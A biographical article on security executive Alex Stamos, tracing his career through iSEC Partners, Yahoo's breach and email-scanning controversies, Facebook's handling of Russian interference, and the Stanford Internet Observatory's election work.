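# Alex Stamos: A Professional Biography

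## What did Stamos do before Facebook?

Alex Stamos (born 1979) is an American computer security executive. He ran security at Yahoo and then at Facebook, and later founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, a centre that studied the abuse of social media. Since September 2026 he has been chief information security officer at Cognition, the maker of the AI coding agent Devin. Reporters attributed his exits from Yahoo and Facebook to disagreements with other executives.

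| From | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| About 2001 | Loudcloud | Senior security engineer |
| About 2002 | @stake | Managing security architect |
| 2004 | iSEC Partners | Co-founder |
| 2012 | Artemis Internet (part of NCC Group) | Chief technology officer |
| March 2014 | Yahoo | Chief information security officer |
| June 2015 | Facebook | Chief security officer |
| 2018 | Stanford University | Adjunct professor; director of the Stanford Internet Observatory from 2019 |
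| 2021 | Krebs Stamos Group | Co-founder |
| 2023 | SentinelOne | Chief trust officer |
| 2025 | Corridor | Chief security officer |
| September 2026 | Cognition | Chief information security officer |

### Security testing, 2001 to 2014

Stamos started out as a security tester and later became a security chief. A tester attacks a client's systems with permission, looking for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make software or hardware do something its owner did not intend. The tester reports the flaws and moves on to the next client. A security chief, whose title may be chief security officer (CSO) or chief information security officer (CISO), is responsible for one company's systems and data year-round. The chief has to get the flaws fixed, which takes engineers and money that other executives often control, and has to deal with break-ins. "I have the end responsibility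 for the personal information of over a billion people," Stamos said of his Yahoo job in a podcast that accompanied The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo's Alex Stamos on e-mail encryption and keeping 1 billion customers secure*.

Stamos graduated from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2001 with a degree in electrical engineering and computer science. According to *4 Things to Know About Yahoo’s New Information Security VP Alex Stamos* (Shandrow, 2014), he spent nearly two years as a security engineer at Loudcloud, later called Opsware, and two more at @stake, a consultancy that helped corporations secure their infrastructure and applications. In 2004 he left to found iSEC Partners in San Francisco with Joel Wallenstrom, Himanshu Dwivedi, Jesse Burns and Scott Stender.

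iSEC sold security testing to Silicon Valley companies and international banks. Its staff probed applications, networks, websites and databases, partly by hand and partly with automated tools, and also trained clients' developers and did forensic work. The best view of the business comes from its sale. In a stock exchange notice of 14 October 2010, NCC Group's *Acquisition of leading US security testing business for £14.4m* (2010), the British buyer told investors that iSEC had over 30 full-time staff, most of them testers, and offices in Seattle and New York as well as San Francisco. (NCC's own history page puts the purchase in 2009, which is wrong.) In the year to July 2010 iSEC had made an operating profit of $2.4m on revenue of $7.8m.

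NCC paid £8.1m ($12.8m) up front and promised up to £6.3m ($10m) more over 26 months if iSEC met performance targets, for a maximum of £14.4m ($22.8m). The maximum was nearly three times iSEC's annual revenue, even though iSEC's debts exceeded its assets by half a million dollars. NCC was buying iSEC's people and recurring contracts, and it kept the founders in charge.

Consultancies like iSEC also publish research, which brings in clients. In 2007 Stamos and several iSEC colleagues presented *Breaking Forensics Software* at the Black Hat security conference. Investigators use forensics software to copy a suspect's disk and search it for evidence, so the software has to read whatever the suspect left there. The team tested two such programs, the commercial EnCase and the open-source Sleuth Kit, by feeding them deliberately damaged disks and files, many of them produced by fuzzing tools, which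 corrupt data automatically. Some of the damaged data made the programs crash or hang. A suspect with the right knowledge could therefore prepare a disk to obstruct a search, even though police and courts had been treating these tools as dependable.

Stamos also worked as an expert in court cases. He assisted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in its suit against Sony BMG over copy-protection software that music CDs installed on buyers' computers. In 2010 he filed a declaration in the litigation over Google's Street View cars, which had recorded traffic from household Wi-Fi networks. When Sony sued George Hotz for breaking the protections on the PlayStation 3, Stamos filed a declaration for Hotz. He was also due to testify for Aaron Swartz, the programmer whom federal prosecutors charged over the bulk download of academic articles through MIT's network. Swartz died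 in January 2013, before the trial. The next day Stamos summarized his planned testimony in a blog post, *The Truth about Aaron Swartz's "Crime"*. He argued that Swartz had been inconsiderate but had not hacked anything, because MIT ran an open network and the article archive let anyone on it download without limit.

By then he had moved to Artemis Internet, a start-up inside NCC. As its chief technology officer, he worked on a plan for a new ending for web addresses, ".secure", and Artemis applied to run it to ICANN, the body that oversees such endings. Anyone can buy a ".com" address and run a site with poor security. Artemis proposed to make minimum security standards a condition of every ".secure" address, so that visitors could infer something about a site's security from its name alone. Stamos received five patents for the work, but Artemis ended up with ".trust" instead, after buying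 the right to run it from Deutsche Post, the German postal company.

In June 2013 the former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor Edward Snowden began to expose the agency's surveillance of internet users, and Stamos became one of the industry's more outspoken critics of it. On 7 June he posted a list of theories about how PRISM, one of the exposed programmes, might work, and commented on each. His aim, as quoted by Shandrow, was to "improve the quality of the public discussion". A later report said that the security firm RSA had taken $10 million from the NSA to make the agency's favoured number generator the default in an RSA product. Encryption depends on numbers that nobody can guess, so a generator with a hidden pattern would make it breakable.

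RSA also hosts the industry's largest conference, where Stamos had spoken in 2012 and 2013. On 27 February 2014 he helped run a rival event across the street, TrustyCon, and gave its opening and closing remarks. Some of the speakers had cancelled talks at RSA's conference over the report, according to SC Media's *Yahoo’s Alex Stamos to join Facebook as CSO*. RSA denied colluding with the agency, as Silicon UK's *Yahoo Selects NSA Critic For Chief Security Role* noted.

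### Security chief at Yahoo

Less than two weeks after TrustyCon, Yahoo announced that it had hired Stamos. The company needed to improve its security. His predecessor, Justin Somaini, had left in January 2013, intruders had broken into Yahoo Mail a year later, and criminals had just used Yahoo's advertising network to infect visitors' computers. Yahoo put Stamos in charge of all information security, including an internal team called the Paranoids.

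Stamos testified about the infected advertisements to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on 15 May 2014, within ten weeks of joining Yahoo. The transcript is in *Online Advertising and Hidden Hazards to Consumer Security and Data Privacy* (2014). Senator John McCain, who had led the inquiry, described an attack that began on 27 December 2013, when few security staff were at work. Malicious software spread through Yahoo's advertisements, without users clicking on anything, and made their computers generate bitcoins for the attackers. Outside firms estimated that it had infected about 27,000 machines.

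McCain blamed a cost-saving practice at companies like Yahoo, which let advertisers deliver advertisements straight to users. A criminal could therefore pass inspection with a harmless file and swap in a harmful one afterwards. Stamos replied that Yahoo inspected every advertisement when it was created and regularly after that, and that the attack had affected only Windows users with outdated versions of Java, a browser add-on. He wanted the senators to look beyond advertising to flaws in browsers and add-ons and to how criminals made their money. His account of the problem is fair, but repeated inspection still left criminals time to swap files between checks, which was McCain's point.

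Much of what Stamos described to the senators was other people's work. Yahoo had made encrypted connections the default for its mail in January 2014, and it finished encrypting the traffic between its data centres in March, the month he arrived. It had announced its bug bounty in the autumn of 2013, after drawing ridicule for rewarding researchers with a $12.50 voucher for T-shirts and other merchandise. The bounty paid outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting a vulnerability.

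The email anti-spoofing policy of April 2014 does fall within Stamos's time at Yahoo. The original standards for internet mail let a sender write any name in the "From:" line, so spammers could pose as friends or banks. Yahoo had earlier written a standard called DKIM, under which the sending domain attaches a cryptographic signature that the receiving provider can check. It had then led a coalition that created DMARC, which lets a domain's owner tell other providers what checks to expect and what to do with mail that fails them. In April 2014 Yahoo became the first major email provider to tell others to discard such mail. Stamos testified that spam posing as mail from yahoo.com addresses fell by over 90 percent. The policy also disrupted mailing lists, which send members' messages from their own servers and so fail the check. He left this out of his opening statement. He had been at Yahoo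 for about a month, so he more likely approved the change than conceived it.

Stamos had a clearer role in end-to-end encryption for email, a project he led at Yahoo in collaboration with Google, according to Hackett (2015), in *Facebook security chief Alex Stamos’ ambitious plan to connect the world—securely*. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Yahoo's existing encryption protected messages on their way to its servers and between them, but Yahoo could read the messages once they arrived. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the email provider cannot read the message or give anyone a readable copy.

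For that reason law enforcement and intelligence officials wanted a way around such encryption, usually called a backdoor. On 23 February 2015 Stamos questioned the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, at a conference of the think tank New America. Just Security's *Transcript* gives the exchange in full. Stamos said the best public cryptographers agreed that nobody can build a backdoor into encryption without weakening it for everyone, and he compared trying to "drilling a hole in the windshield". Rogers answered that the NSA had world-class cryptographers of its own. Stamos then asked whether Yahoo, which had about 1.3 billion users around the world, should also build a backdoor for China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Israel or France if it built one for the United States.

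Rogers said that the question was not "designed to elicit a response". When pressed, he acknowledged "international implications" and said several times that "we can work our way through this". He wanted a public legal framework, rather than the NSA or the FBI alone, to determine what the agencies could read, and he disliked the word "backdoor" because it suggested something shady. Lever (2015) reported in *NSA chief seeks compromise on encrypted phone snooping* that Rogers had called earlier that day for a compromise that would let the agencies read encrypted devices to fight terrorism while protecting users' rights.

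The two men largely failed to address each other's arguments. A law can set who may use a built-in weakness, but it cannot stop a thief or a foreign intelligence service from finding it, and Rogers's only answer to that was his confidence that such access was feasible. Stamos cited experts instead of arguing the technical point himself, and he did not say how the police should pursue a suspect whose messages nobody else can read. He had the stronger argument about other governments, because Rogers never named a rule that would give Washington access and refuse it to Beijing.

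### The stolen user database

When Stamos asked Rogers those questions, he already knew that Russian hackers had stolen much of Yahoo's user database. The public did not learn of the theft until September 2016, fifteen months after he left Yahoo.

The fullest account is an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Altaba (2018), as the remainder of Yahoo was renamed after the telephone company Verizon bought its main business, attached the order to a filing. The order refers to the "Chief Information Security Officer" without naming him, but Stamos held that post throughout the relevant months. In late 2014 the security team discovered a severe intrusion by hackers associated with Russia. By December the team, including Stamos, had determined that the hackers had copied files with the personal data of at least 108 million users and had probably taken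 the entire database, which covered billions. The files held names, email addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth, security questions and answers, and hashed passwords, which a mathematical function has turned into seemingly random characters. The team called this data the company's "crown jewels". The hackers had also read the mail of 26 users targeted for their connections to Russia.

The SEC found that within days, the security chief told senior management and the legal department several times that hackers had stolen the data of hundreds of millions of users. The executives and lawyers did not properly assess what the theft meant for the business or whether the law required Yahoo to disclose it, and they did not tell the auditors or outside counsel. Yahoo notified only the 26 users. For almost two years, its reports to investors described a data breach as something that might happen.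 In July 2016, when it agreed to sell its main business to Verizon for $4.8 billion, it stated in the contract that it knew of no serious breach. After Yahoo disclosed the theft, Verizon cut the price by $350 million. SEC (2018) announced a $35 million penalty, which Yahoo accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's order supports Stamos on whether he told his superiors. Yahoo had already conceded part of this in its annual report for 2016, which said that its lawyers had enough information in 2014 to warrant substantial further inquiry and "did not sufficiently pursue it". Stamos stayed at Yahoo for six more months without a warning going out to the hundreds of millions of users whose data was stolen. The SEC was enforcing duties to investors, and did not examine whether he pressed for a warning or what he did when none went out.

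An even larger theft took place before Stamos arrived. In August 2013, hackers took data from more than a billion Yahoo accounts, which the company discovered only in 2016. Yahoo had protected the passwords with MD5, a hashing method that experts had declared broken in 2008. *Why Yahoo's Security Problems Are a Story of Too Little, Too Late* (Toh, 2016) reports that, according to former security staff, the company had at times refused their requests for better tools, including stronger cryptography, as too expensive, too complicated or too low a priority. They said the problems began before Marissa Mayer became chief executive in 2012 and continued under her. Yahoo responded that it had invested more than $250 million in security since 2012. Some of Stamos's staff thought they were making progress against the Russian hackers, but according to the SEC's findings, the same group kept targeting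 the user database through 2015 and into 2016.

### The email scan and his resignation

In May 2015 Yahoo's security team found a program on the company's mail servers that was monitoring all incoming messages. The team first thought the hackers were back, but Yahoo's own email engineers had written the program, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (4 October 2016), which relied on unnamed sources.

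By their account, Yahoo's lawyers received a classified directive to search incoming mail for a specific string of characters on behalf of the NSA or the FBI. Mayer and other executives chose to comply, partly because they expected to lose a court challenge, as Yahoo had over a 2007 demand. Mayer and the general counsel, Ron Bell, bypassed the security team and had the email engineers build a program that picked out matching messages and stored them for remote retrieval. The security team found the program within weeks, and Stamos resigned when he learned that Mayer had authorised it. He reportedly told his staff that she had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers reach the stored messages.

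If this is right, Yahoo installed the program about two months after his exchange with Rogers. Yahoo had access to the text of emails on its servers, so the program did not require a backdoor in encryption. If users had adopted the end-to-end encryption that Stamos was working on, this kind of search would have found nothing in the text of their messages. Some specialists in surveillance law told Reuters that Yahoo could have objected to the breadth of the demand and to having to write new software. Others thought the surveillance court could order a search for a term instead of an account, since searches of the traffic on phone companies' networks had already survived legal challenge.

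The account of Stamos's resignation from Yahoo relies mainly on former employees. The early version of the story cited two former employees and a third person, and attributed the link between the scan and his departure to the two employees. The later version, *Yahoo Secretly Scanned Customer Emails for U.S. Intelligence* (Menn, 2016), cited three former employees and a fourth person. Stamos declined an interview through a Facebook spokesman. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that some readers doubted the report's precision because it used "scanning" emails in one place and "searching" them in another. That loose wording leaves some doubt about how the program worked but has little bearing on why Stamos left.

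Yahoo's replies did little to weaken the report. On the first day it said only that it was a law-abiding company. The next day it called the article misleading and said, in the present tense, that "the mail scanning described in the article does not exist on our systems." Fox Business' *Yahoo doesn't deny email scanning, calls story 'misleading'* pointed out that Yahoo did not say whether it had scanned mail in the past or whether the software might exist outside its systems. The statement also did not mention Stamos's departure.

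Stamos announced on Facebook on 24 June 2015 that he was joining the company, and the reasons he gave publicly that year did not concern Yahoo. He wrote that the industry had a duty to build "the safest, most trustworthy products possible" and that no company was better placed than Facebook to do it (quoted in Snyder, 2015, *Facebook poached this influential Yahoo exec*). Six weeks into the job, he told Hackett that he had come to Facebook for the skill and ambition of its security team and for the quality of its adversaries, which "sharpens the mind".

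None of this contradicts the sources. People rarely criticize an old employer when announcing a new job, and a classified directive would have left him little freedom to discuss this dispute. The dates are also consistent with the sources' account, since the program was discovered in May and he announced his move in late June. But they are equally consistent with Facebook having already been recruiting him, as its previous security chief, Joe Sullivan, had left for Uber in April. The scan may have been his only reason for leaving or the last of several, and the only people reported to have called it the cause are former colleagues who did not give their names. He started at Facebook on 29 June 2015.

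## What did he do at Facebook, and why did he leave?

### His remit

Facebook gave Stamos a wider job than Yahoo had. In a 2018 interview with the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, he said the work dealt with two kinds of risk. One was intrusion, in which attackers break into Facebook's networks or exploit flaws in its products to steal data or money. The other was misuse, in which people use the products to harm others. The industry calls work on misuse "trust and safety". Stamos supervised teams that dealt with child sexual abuse, terrorism and fraud, and a threat intelligence team that looked for hackers working for governments.

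Stamos told CAFE (2020), a podcast company, that most of his job was still traditional information security, and that this part was easier than at Yahoo because Facebook had money and modern systems. He did not write the content policy, the rules on what users may post, or run the advertising system or News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook's software ranks for each user. In Frontline's *Alex Stamos*, a September 2018 interview, he said the safety and security teams worked "over kind of in the corner" and had too little contact with the people who designed these products. He had the job of finding Russian propagandists but little say over News Feed and advertising, the systems that carried their posts.

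### What his team saw in 2016

Two Russian organisations used Facebook to interfere in American politics around the 2016 presidential election. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, stole emails from prominent Democrats and leaked them. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran fake American accounts that posted about divisive subjects such as race and immigration. Stamos's team was watching the GRU and mostly missed the Internet Research Agency.

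In the spring of 2016, the team noticed GRU hackers using Facebook to research possible targets connected to the election. Hackers do this before an attack to learn a person's email addresses and relatives, so they can write a message convincing enough to get a password or deliver malicious software. The team reported the activity to the FBI's cyber division and, by Stamos's account, then heard nothing for several months. Before election day, the hackers created fake personas under the name DCLeaks to pass stolen material to journalists. Facebook shut those accounts down, according to its *New York Times Update* (2018).

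The Internet Research Agency should have surprised Facebook less, because The New York Times had exposed it in 2015, shortly before Stamos arrived, and Facebook had removed some of its accounts that year. Stamos gave Frontline several reasons why his team then lost track of it. About half of the threat intelligence staff came from US intelligence agencies, and they looked for hacking, as the FBI and private security firms did. A separate group at Facebook handled fake news and treated it as a quality problem rather than the work of an adversary. Nobody in the government warned the company about propaganda during the campaign. But he also said that he had a dedicated team studying how governments used the platform to cause harm, including through disinformation, so he cannot blame the failure on the limits of his role.

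After the election, his team wrote up everything it knew about Russian activity and gave the report to senior executives. The findings were "a big surprise" to product team leaders at meetings in early December 2016. Stamos took this as a sign that his own side had failed to inform the people who could change the product. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other executives then ordered a study of how much fake news Facebook had carried and how much of it was Russian.

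The investigators first built a classifier, software that picked out politically divisive posts from the billions that users had made. They then looked for clusters of accounts working together to push such posts, and tried to identify the people behind each one. They traced most clusters to people outside Russia who were trying to make money by drawing Facebook users to websites full of advertisements. The team found no obvious profit motive behind four clusters, and could not work out who ran them. It used what it had learned to protect the upcoming French and German elections, and stopped investigating the American one.

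### The April 2017 paper and the Black Hat keynote

Facebook published some of the results on 27 April 2017 in *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). Jen Weedon managed Facebook's threat intelligence team, and William Nuland was one of its analysts. The paper defined an information operation as action by a government or an organised non-state group to distort political sentiment at home or abroad, usually for a strategic or geopolitical purpose. Researchers more often call this an influence operation, meaning a covert, organised effort to shape opinion.

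The paper distinguished such operations from several things people were then calling "fake news". False news means articles that pose as factual but contain deliberate misstatements, and their publishers may only want money. Disinformation is inaccurate material that someone spreads on purpose, while misinformation spreads without malicious intent. False amplifiers are fake accounts that act together to manipulate political discussion, for example by discouraging one party's supporters or promoting the most sensational voices. Weedon and colleagues found that people, not automated "bots", ran most of the false amplification on Facebook.

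The definition's weak point is the word "distort", since an ordinary election campaign also tries to change political sentiment. Facebook avoided judging what counted as distortion by looking at how accounts behaved rather than what they posted. Its systems searched for signs such as repeated posting of the same material, and they helped the company act against more than 30,000 fake accounts in France before the 2017 election.

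On the American election, the paper described how unnamed attackers stole private material, set up websites to host it, and used fake personas to draw attention to it. A separate set of fake accounts promoted themes from the stolen material. To estimate the effect, Facebook staff measured the total reach of posts about civic matters from September to December 2016 and found that accounts they had tied to information operations made up less than 0.1 percent of it. The estimate could cover only accounts Facebook already knew about, and the company had not yet found the Internet Research Agency's main network. Even a tiny share of the political content on Facebook can be a very large number of views.

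The paper does not name Russia. Weedon and colleagues wrote that Facebook was "not in a position to make definitive attribution", but that its data did not contradict a January 2017 report by the Director of National Intelligence, which blamed Russia. They linked to that report in a footnote. Facebook later said it had considered the Director best placed to identify the source. Stamos told Frontline that the company had discussed naming Russia internally, that it was "a big fight for us to do anything", and that the company had told Congress what it believed.

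The paper's caution was accurate for the clusters that the team could not trace. It is harder to defend for the GRU, whose hackers the team had tracked and reported to the FBI before the election. Facebook chose not to tell the public this. Even so, according to Stamos, no other company or government agency had published anything as detailed. *Facebook could tell us how Russia interfered in our elections*, an outside commentary, ranked the paper among the most important intelligence documents on the subject, but also asked in its headline why Facebook would not say more.

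In July 2017 Stamos gave the keynote at Black Hat, where he had presented his forensics research ten years earlier. He asked the security profession to broaden its idea of security to include the harms people commonly suffer, and to recruit a more diverse workforce. Reused passwords, which he discussed in the Hoover interview, are one example. People use one password on many sites, criminals steal it from one site and try it on the rest, and Facebook was catching between half a million and a million such logins a day. The technique is simple and seldom makes the news. His own team's experience also supported his argument, because specialists in sophisticated hacking had overlooked people who simply opened fake accounts and posted.

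### The September 2017 advertising disclosure

As late as 20 July 2017, Facebook said it had seen no evidence of Russians buying advertisements, as Silicon Republic's *From bots to George Soros* (2017) noted. Members of Congress who received classified briefings kept asking about such purchases anyway. Stamos told Frontline that he personally asked them to share what they knew or get it declassified, but got nothing. His team assumed the government had found something, and they tried to find it too.

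The team gathered the politically related advertisements from before the election, grouped the linked accounts that had bought them, and checked each group for signs of a connection to Russia. After thousands of false positives, it found one large network, which it eventually traced to the Internet Research Agency. The agency used the advertisements mainly to recruit people into groups on opposing sides of an issue, such as immigration, and then sent each side more extreme material for free.

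On 6 September Stamos (2017) announced the result on Facebook's website. About 470 fake accounts and Pages, which had "likely operated out of Russia", had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017. Most of the advertisements did not mention the election or a candidate. They cost about $33 each on average, and Stamos later said that the buyers never spent enough for a Facebook employee to talk to them. The post also reported that about $50,000 had been spent on some 2,200 other advertisements with weak signs of a Russian origin, such as an account in the United States with its language set to Russian. Facebook had not connected these to any organised effort, so the two sums should not be added together.

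Eight weeks later Facebook told Congress that Russian material might have reached 126 million people. This figure covered unpaid posts, while the September disclosure had covered advertisements, so the earlier disclosure was not the gross understatement it seemed to be. According to PBS (2017), the Internet Research Agency had set up 120 Pages, which published more than 80,000 of these posts. About 29 million people received them directly, The Washington Times (2017) reported, and likes and shares could have brought the total to 126 million. Facebook estimated that the advertisements had reached 10 million people, but a heading in Quartz's *Four frightening facts Facebook disclosed at the Congressional hearing today* wrongly said that 126 million had seen them.

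| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1 percent (April 2017) | Share of the reach of civic posts, September to December 2016, that came from accounts Facebook had tied to information operations |
| About $100,000 (September 2017) | Money that about 470 fake accounts and Pages spent on advertisements |
| 10 million people (by October 2017) | Estimated audience for those advertisements |
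| 126 million people (October 2017) | Possible audience for the Internet Research Agency's unpaid posts, 2015 to 2017 |

The September post was accurate about advertising, but a reader could easily have mistaken $100,000 for the size of the whole operation. Stamos mentioned that the accounts had "amplified" divisive messages but gave no number for their unpaid posts. He later conceded that releasing one figure after another had not been "a good strategy".

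### The dispute over disclosure and his departure

Stamos's relations with other executives worsened that autumn. After his team tied the fake accounts to Russia, he told the board that he had no confidence the team had found everything. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, felt blindsided and yelled at him the next day, but later apologised. He described this in a November 2018 Washington Post column, which Valley News reprinted as *Not only Facebook must change*.

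In public he still defended the company. In October 2017 he complained on Twitter that journalists misunderstood the problems it faced, and warned that government solutions might be worse. Fortune (2017) acknowledged that he might be sincere but suspected that his tweets served Facebook's effort to keep regulators away.

Just before Thanksgiving, Stamos proposed restructuring the security organisation because he thought its structure had hampered the work on the 2016 election. Facebook restructured it, but not as he had proposed, and he announced the change in January 2018. According to Fleishman (2018), the New York Times reported that the company made the change over his objections and that his team shrank from 120 people to three. Much of the responsibility for preventing harm moved to the product teams. Stamos told Frontline that this was "the smart move" and overdue, so he seems to have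 agreed with the principle even though it left him with little to run.

The Times first reported his planned exit on 19 March 2018, citing seven current and former employees, according to Tom's Hardware. They said he had argued for more disclosure of Russian interference and met resistance. The Times also reported that he had clashed with Sandberg and others, planned to leave in December when Facebook reassigned his duties, and agreed to stay until August, according to Engadget's *Facebook security chief is reportedly leaving over misinformation dispute* (2018). Stamos replied on Twitter that he was "still fully engaged" at Facebook but that his role had changed, as SiliconANGLE's *Facebook security chief will leave the company amid Russian disinformation scandal* (2018) reported.

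Four days later he gave his colleagues a fuller answer in an internal memo, which BuzzFeed News published in July. He wrote that the reorganisation had left a mismatch between the responsibility he felt as chief security officer and what he could still do. He said he had told colleagues he would stay through August, and that someone had leaked this in a way that made it look like "rage-quitting". He also wrote that Sandberg had "absolutely not" told him to avoid investigating or disclosing Russian activity. He admitted he had not always agreed with the compromises over what to disclose, but thought his colleagues had acted in good faith.

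He also rejected the role of hero. "I deserve as much blame (or more) as any other exec at the company," he wrote of the 2016 election, and he credited the threat intelligence staff with the good work. He blamed Facebook's troubles on "tens of thousands of small decisions" over a decade. He wanted the company to put less weight on short-term growth, reward employees for holding a product back when that was wiser, and listen when people called a feature "creepy". He also wanted it to be "willing to pick sides when there are clear moral or humanitarian issues".

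One of his proposals conflicts with his own experience. In the memo, he urged Facebook to collect less data and keep it only as long as it served users. But he told Frontline that his team could not have found the Russian advertisements of 2016 if Facebook had deleted the data by the summer of 2017. He acknowledged the trade-off in that interview but not in the memo.

Stamos was still Facebook's public face on security when it announced on 31 July 2018 that it had removed 32 Pages and accounts used in an attempt to manipulate American politics. News of his move to Stanford came out the next day, and he left on 17 August.

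The argument started again on 14 November, when the Times published a longer investigation. The Times reported that Zuckerberg and Sandberg had "ignored warning signs" that foreign operatives could exploit the platform, according to CyberScoop's *Facebook’s former security boss embarks on apology tour*. Facebook denied that it had known of Russian activity in the spring of 2016 and been slow to investigate at every turn. It also said that nobody had discouraged Stamos from looking into Russia after the election, citing his own tweets as confirmation.

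In his column that weekend, Stamos supported the company on this point, writing that nobody had told him not to examine Russian activity or tried to lie about the findings. But he contradicted it by writing that after the election Facebook "stuck to a public-communications strategy of minimization and denial", which it dropped only in early 2018. He thought it should have acted much earlier and disclosed more openly. He also blamed the intelligence agencies for providing little help, Congress for grandstanding, and news organisations for publishing thousands of stories based on emails that the GRU had stolen.

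His denial that anyone blocked the investigation is credible because he repeated it after leaving, in the same column in which he attacked the company's public statements. It also fits the executives' decision in December 2016 to order more investigation. The Times's sources had stronger support for their claims about disclosure, since Stamos himself confirmed disagreements over it. The only reason he gave in writing for leaving was the loss of his responsibilities. The dispute may still have contributed. He had asked for the restructuring in response to the failures of 2016, and Facebook may have cut his role partly because of the arguments that followed, but nothing he or the company published settles whether it did.

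### Which criticisms apply to him?

The strongest criticism of Stamos himself concerns the slow response to Russia. The Internet Research Agency's advertisements began in June 2015, the month he joined, and ran into May 2017, after his paper on information operations came out. Facebook disclosed them ten months after the 2016 US election. He had reasons for the delay, including the European elections, but finding hostile governments on the platform was his team's job, and he accepted the blame.

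He bears less responsibility for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, because the data was taken before he joined. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, which had been taken through an interface that let apps see information about a user's friends. When the scandal broke in March 2018, he objected on Twitter to calling it a "breach", then deleted the tweets. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook's Security Chief Is Reportedly Leaving Over How The Company Handles Misinformation* quoted his point that Facebook had since closed off this kind of access. His objection was technically sound, because nobody had broken into Facebook's systems, but it was little comfort to the people whose data was taken. By the time of the Hoover interview, he was calling it "theft".

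The delay in telling users does fall within his time there. Facebook knew about the misuse in 2015 but did not notify the people affected until 2018. In his memo, Stamos said the dates showed that the scandal could not be why he was leaving, but he did not say whether he had known about the misuse or argued for telling users. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data for more than two years. A security chief is not normally responsible for a company's statements to investors. Still, Facebook was the second company the SEC had penalised for misleading investors about the loss or misuse of user data while he ran its security.

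Facebook's failures in Myanmar and the Philippines fell partly within Stamos's remit. UN investigators concluded in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, where the army had carried out mass violence against the Rohingya minority. Stamos told CAFE that violence in Southeast Asia was a consequence of Facebook's growth team pushing the product into countries and languages the company was not ready for. He did not run that team or set the rules on hate speech, but his team was responsible for dealing with government-run fake accounts in any country.

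In the Philippines, the journalist Maria Ressa accused Facebook of doing nothing while supporters of President Rodrigo Duterte used it to attack his critics. Stamos acknowledged to Frontline that his team had known that governments were abusing the platform. He said that Facebook should remove fake accounts that amplified such a leader's message, but that silencing his many real supporters would be "digital colonialism". The distinction is reasonable, but Ressa had accused Facebook of inaction, and Stamos did not say what his team had done about the fake accounts there.

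## What did the Stanford Internet Observatory do, and what happened to it?

### From Facebook to Stanford

Stamos was teaching at Stanford before he left Facebook. In spring 2018 he piloted a "hack lab", a course on cyber attack and defence for students without a technical background. That summer he accepted fellowships at the Hoover Institution and at the Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford's centre for international affairs. The Freeman Spogli Institute announced them in *Cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos joins Stanford University as fellow*.

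In June 2019 Stamos founded the Stanford Internet Observatory to study how people misuse the internet to cause harm, and to develop technical and policy responses. At Facebook he could search the company's own records, which outsiders could not do. He told Reuters, in *Craigslist founder, Facebook's ex-security chief team up over 2020 online fears*, that the ability to do academic research on online activity "has never been worse". He partly blamed pressure on Facebook to protect users' privacy. He wanted technology companies to share their tools and datasets with researchers, according to TheWrap's *Former Facebook Security Chief Gets $5 Million From Craigslist Founder*.

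Craig Newmark, founder of the classified advertising site Craigslist, gave the Observatory $5 million through his charity to help recruit a team of nearly a dozen people. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation also funded the Observatory's operations. By 2020 Stamos had seven staff researchers. Renée DiResta, who studied how false stories spread on social networks, managed the research, and David Thiel was chief technologist.

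Teaching was part of the Observatory's plan from the start. Computer science students learn how to keep intruders out of a system, but trust and safety deals with people who misuse a service without breaking into it, such as a fraudster who messages victims from an ordinary account. Stamos had supervised this work at Facebook. In autumn 2019 he began teaching Trust & Safety Engineering, a course on how people abuse consumer services and how companies can respond through their staff, product design and software. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Stanford Internet Observatory Seeks to Detect Internet Abuse in Real Time*, he described the curriculum as a first in computer science education. The Observatory also started a research conference on the subject and, in 2021, the Journal of Online Trust and Safety.

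### The Election Integrity Partnership

The Observatory's best-known project, the Election Integrity Partnership, began with four students it had funded to work as volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a federal agency that helps protect election systems. Chris Krebs, later Stamos's business partner, was running CISA at the time. The students noticed that no federal agency was responsible for tracking false claims about voting that came from inside the United States. They took the idea of filling this gap to the Observatory, which presented a plan to CISA on 9 July 2020. On 26 July, a hundred days before the presidential election, the Observatory formed the partnership with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

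The partners tracked only four kinds of content: false information about how to vote, attempts to scare people away from voting, encouragement to cheat, and unsupported claims that the results were illegitimate. They excluded attacks on a candidate's character or record. About 120 analysts, many of them students, logged each case as a "ticket" in ordinary project-management software.

*The Long Fuse* (2021), the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, describes how the partnership handled one ticket. On 13 October 2020 a civil society group sent in a Facebook post that gave voters well-meant but misleading advice about marks on ballots. The group explained that such marks have a legitimate purpose in some states, so the advice could confuse voters there. A first analyst archived the post, worked through a standard list of questions and found that users were copying the text word for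 word onto other platforms. A more senior analyst then gave Facebook and Twitter access to the ticket so that each could judge the post against its own rules. A manager also alerted the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that passed such warnings to election officials. An analyst monitored the case until the companies had replied, then closed the ticket. *The Long Fuse* does not record what either company decided.

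Between 3 September and 19 November 2020, the partnership handled 639 tickets within its scope, and 72 percent of them concerned claims that the election was illegitimate. On 7 December, its software visited all 4,832 links from the tickets to see what had happened to them.

| What the software found | Share of links | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No visible action | 65 percent | 3,140 |
| Warning label | 21 percent | 1,015 |
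| Content gone | 13 percent | 630 |
| Content hidden behind a warning | 1 percent | 50 |

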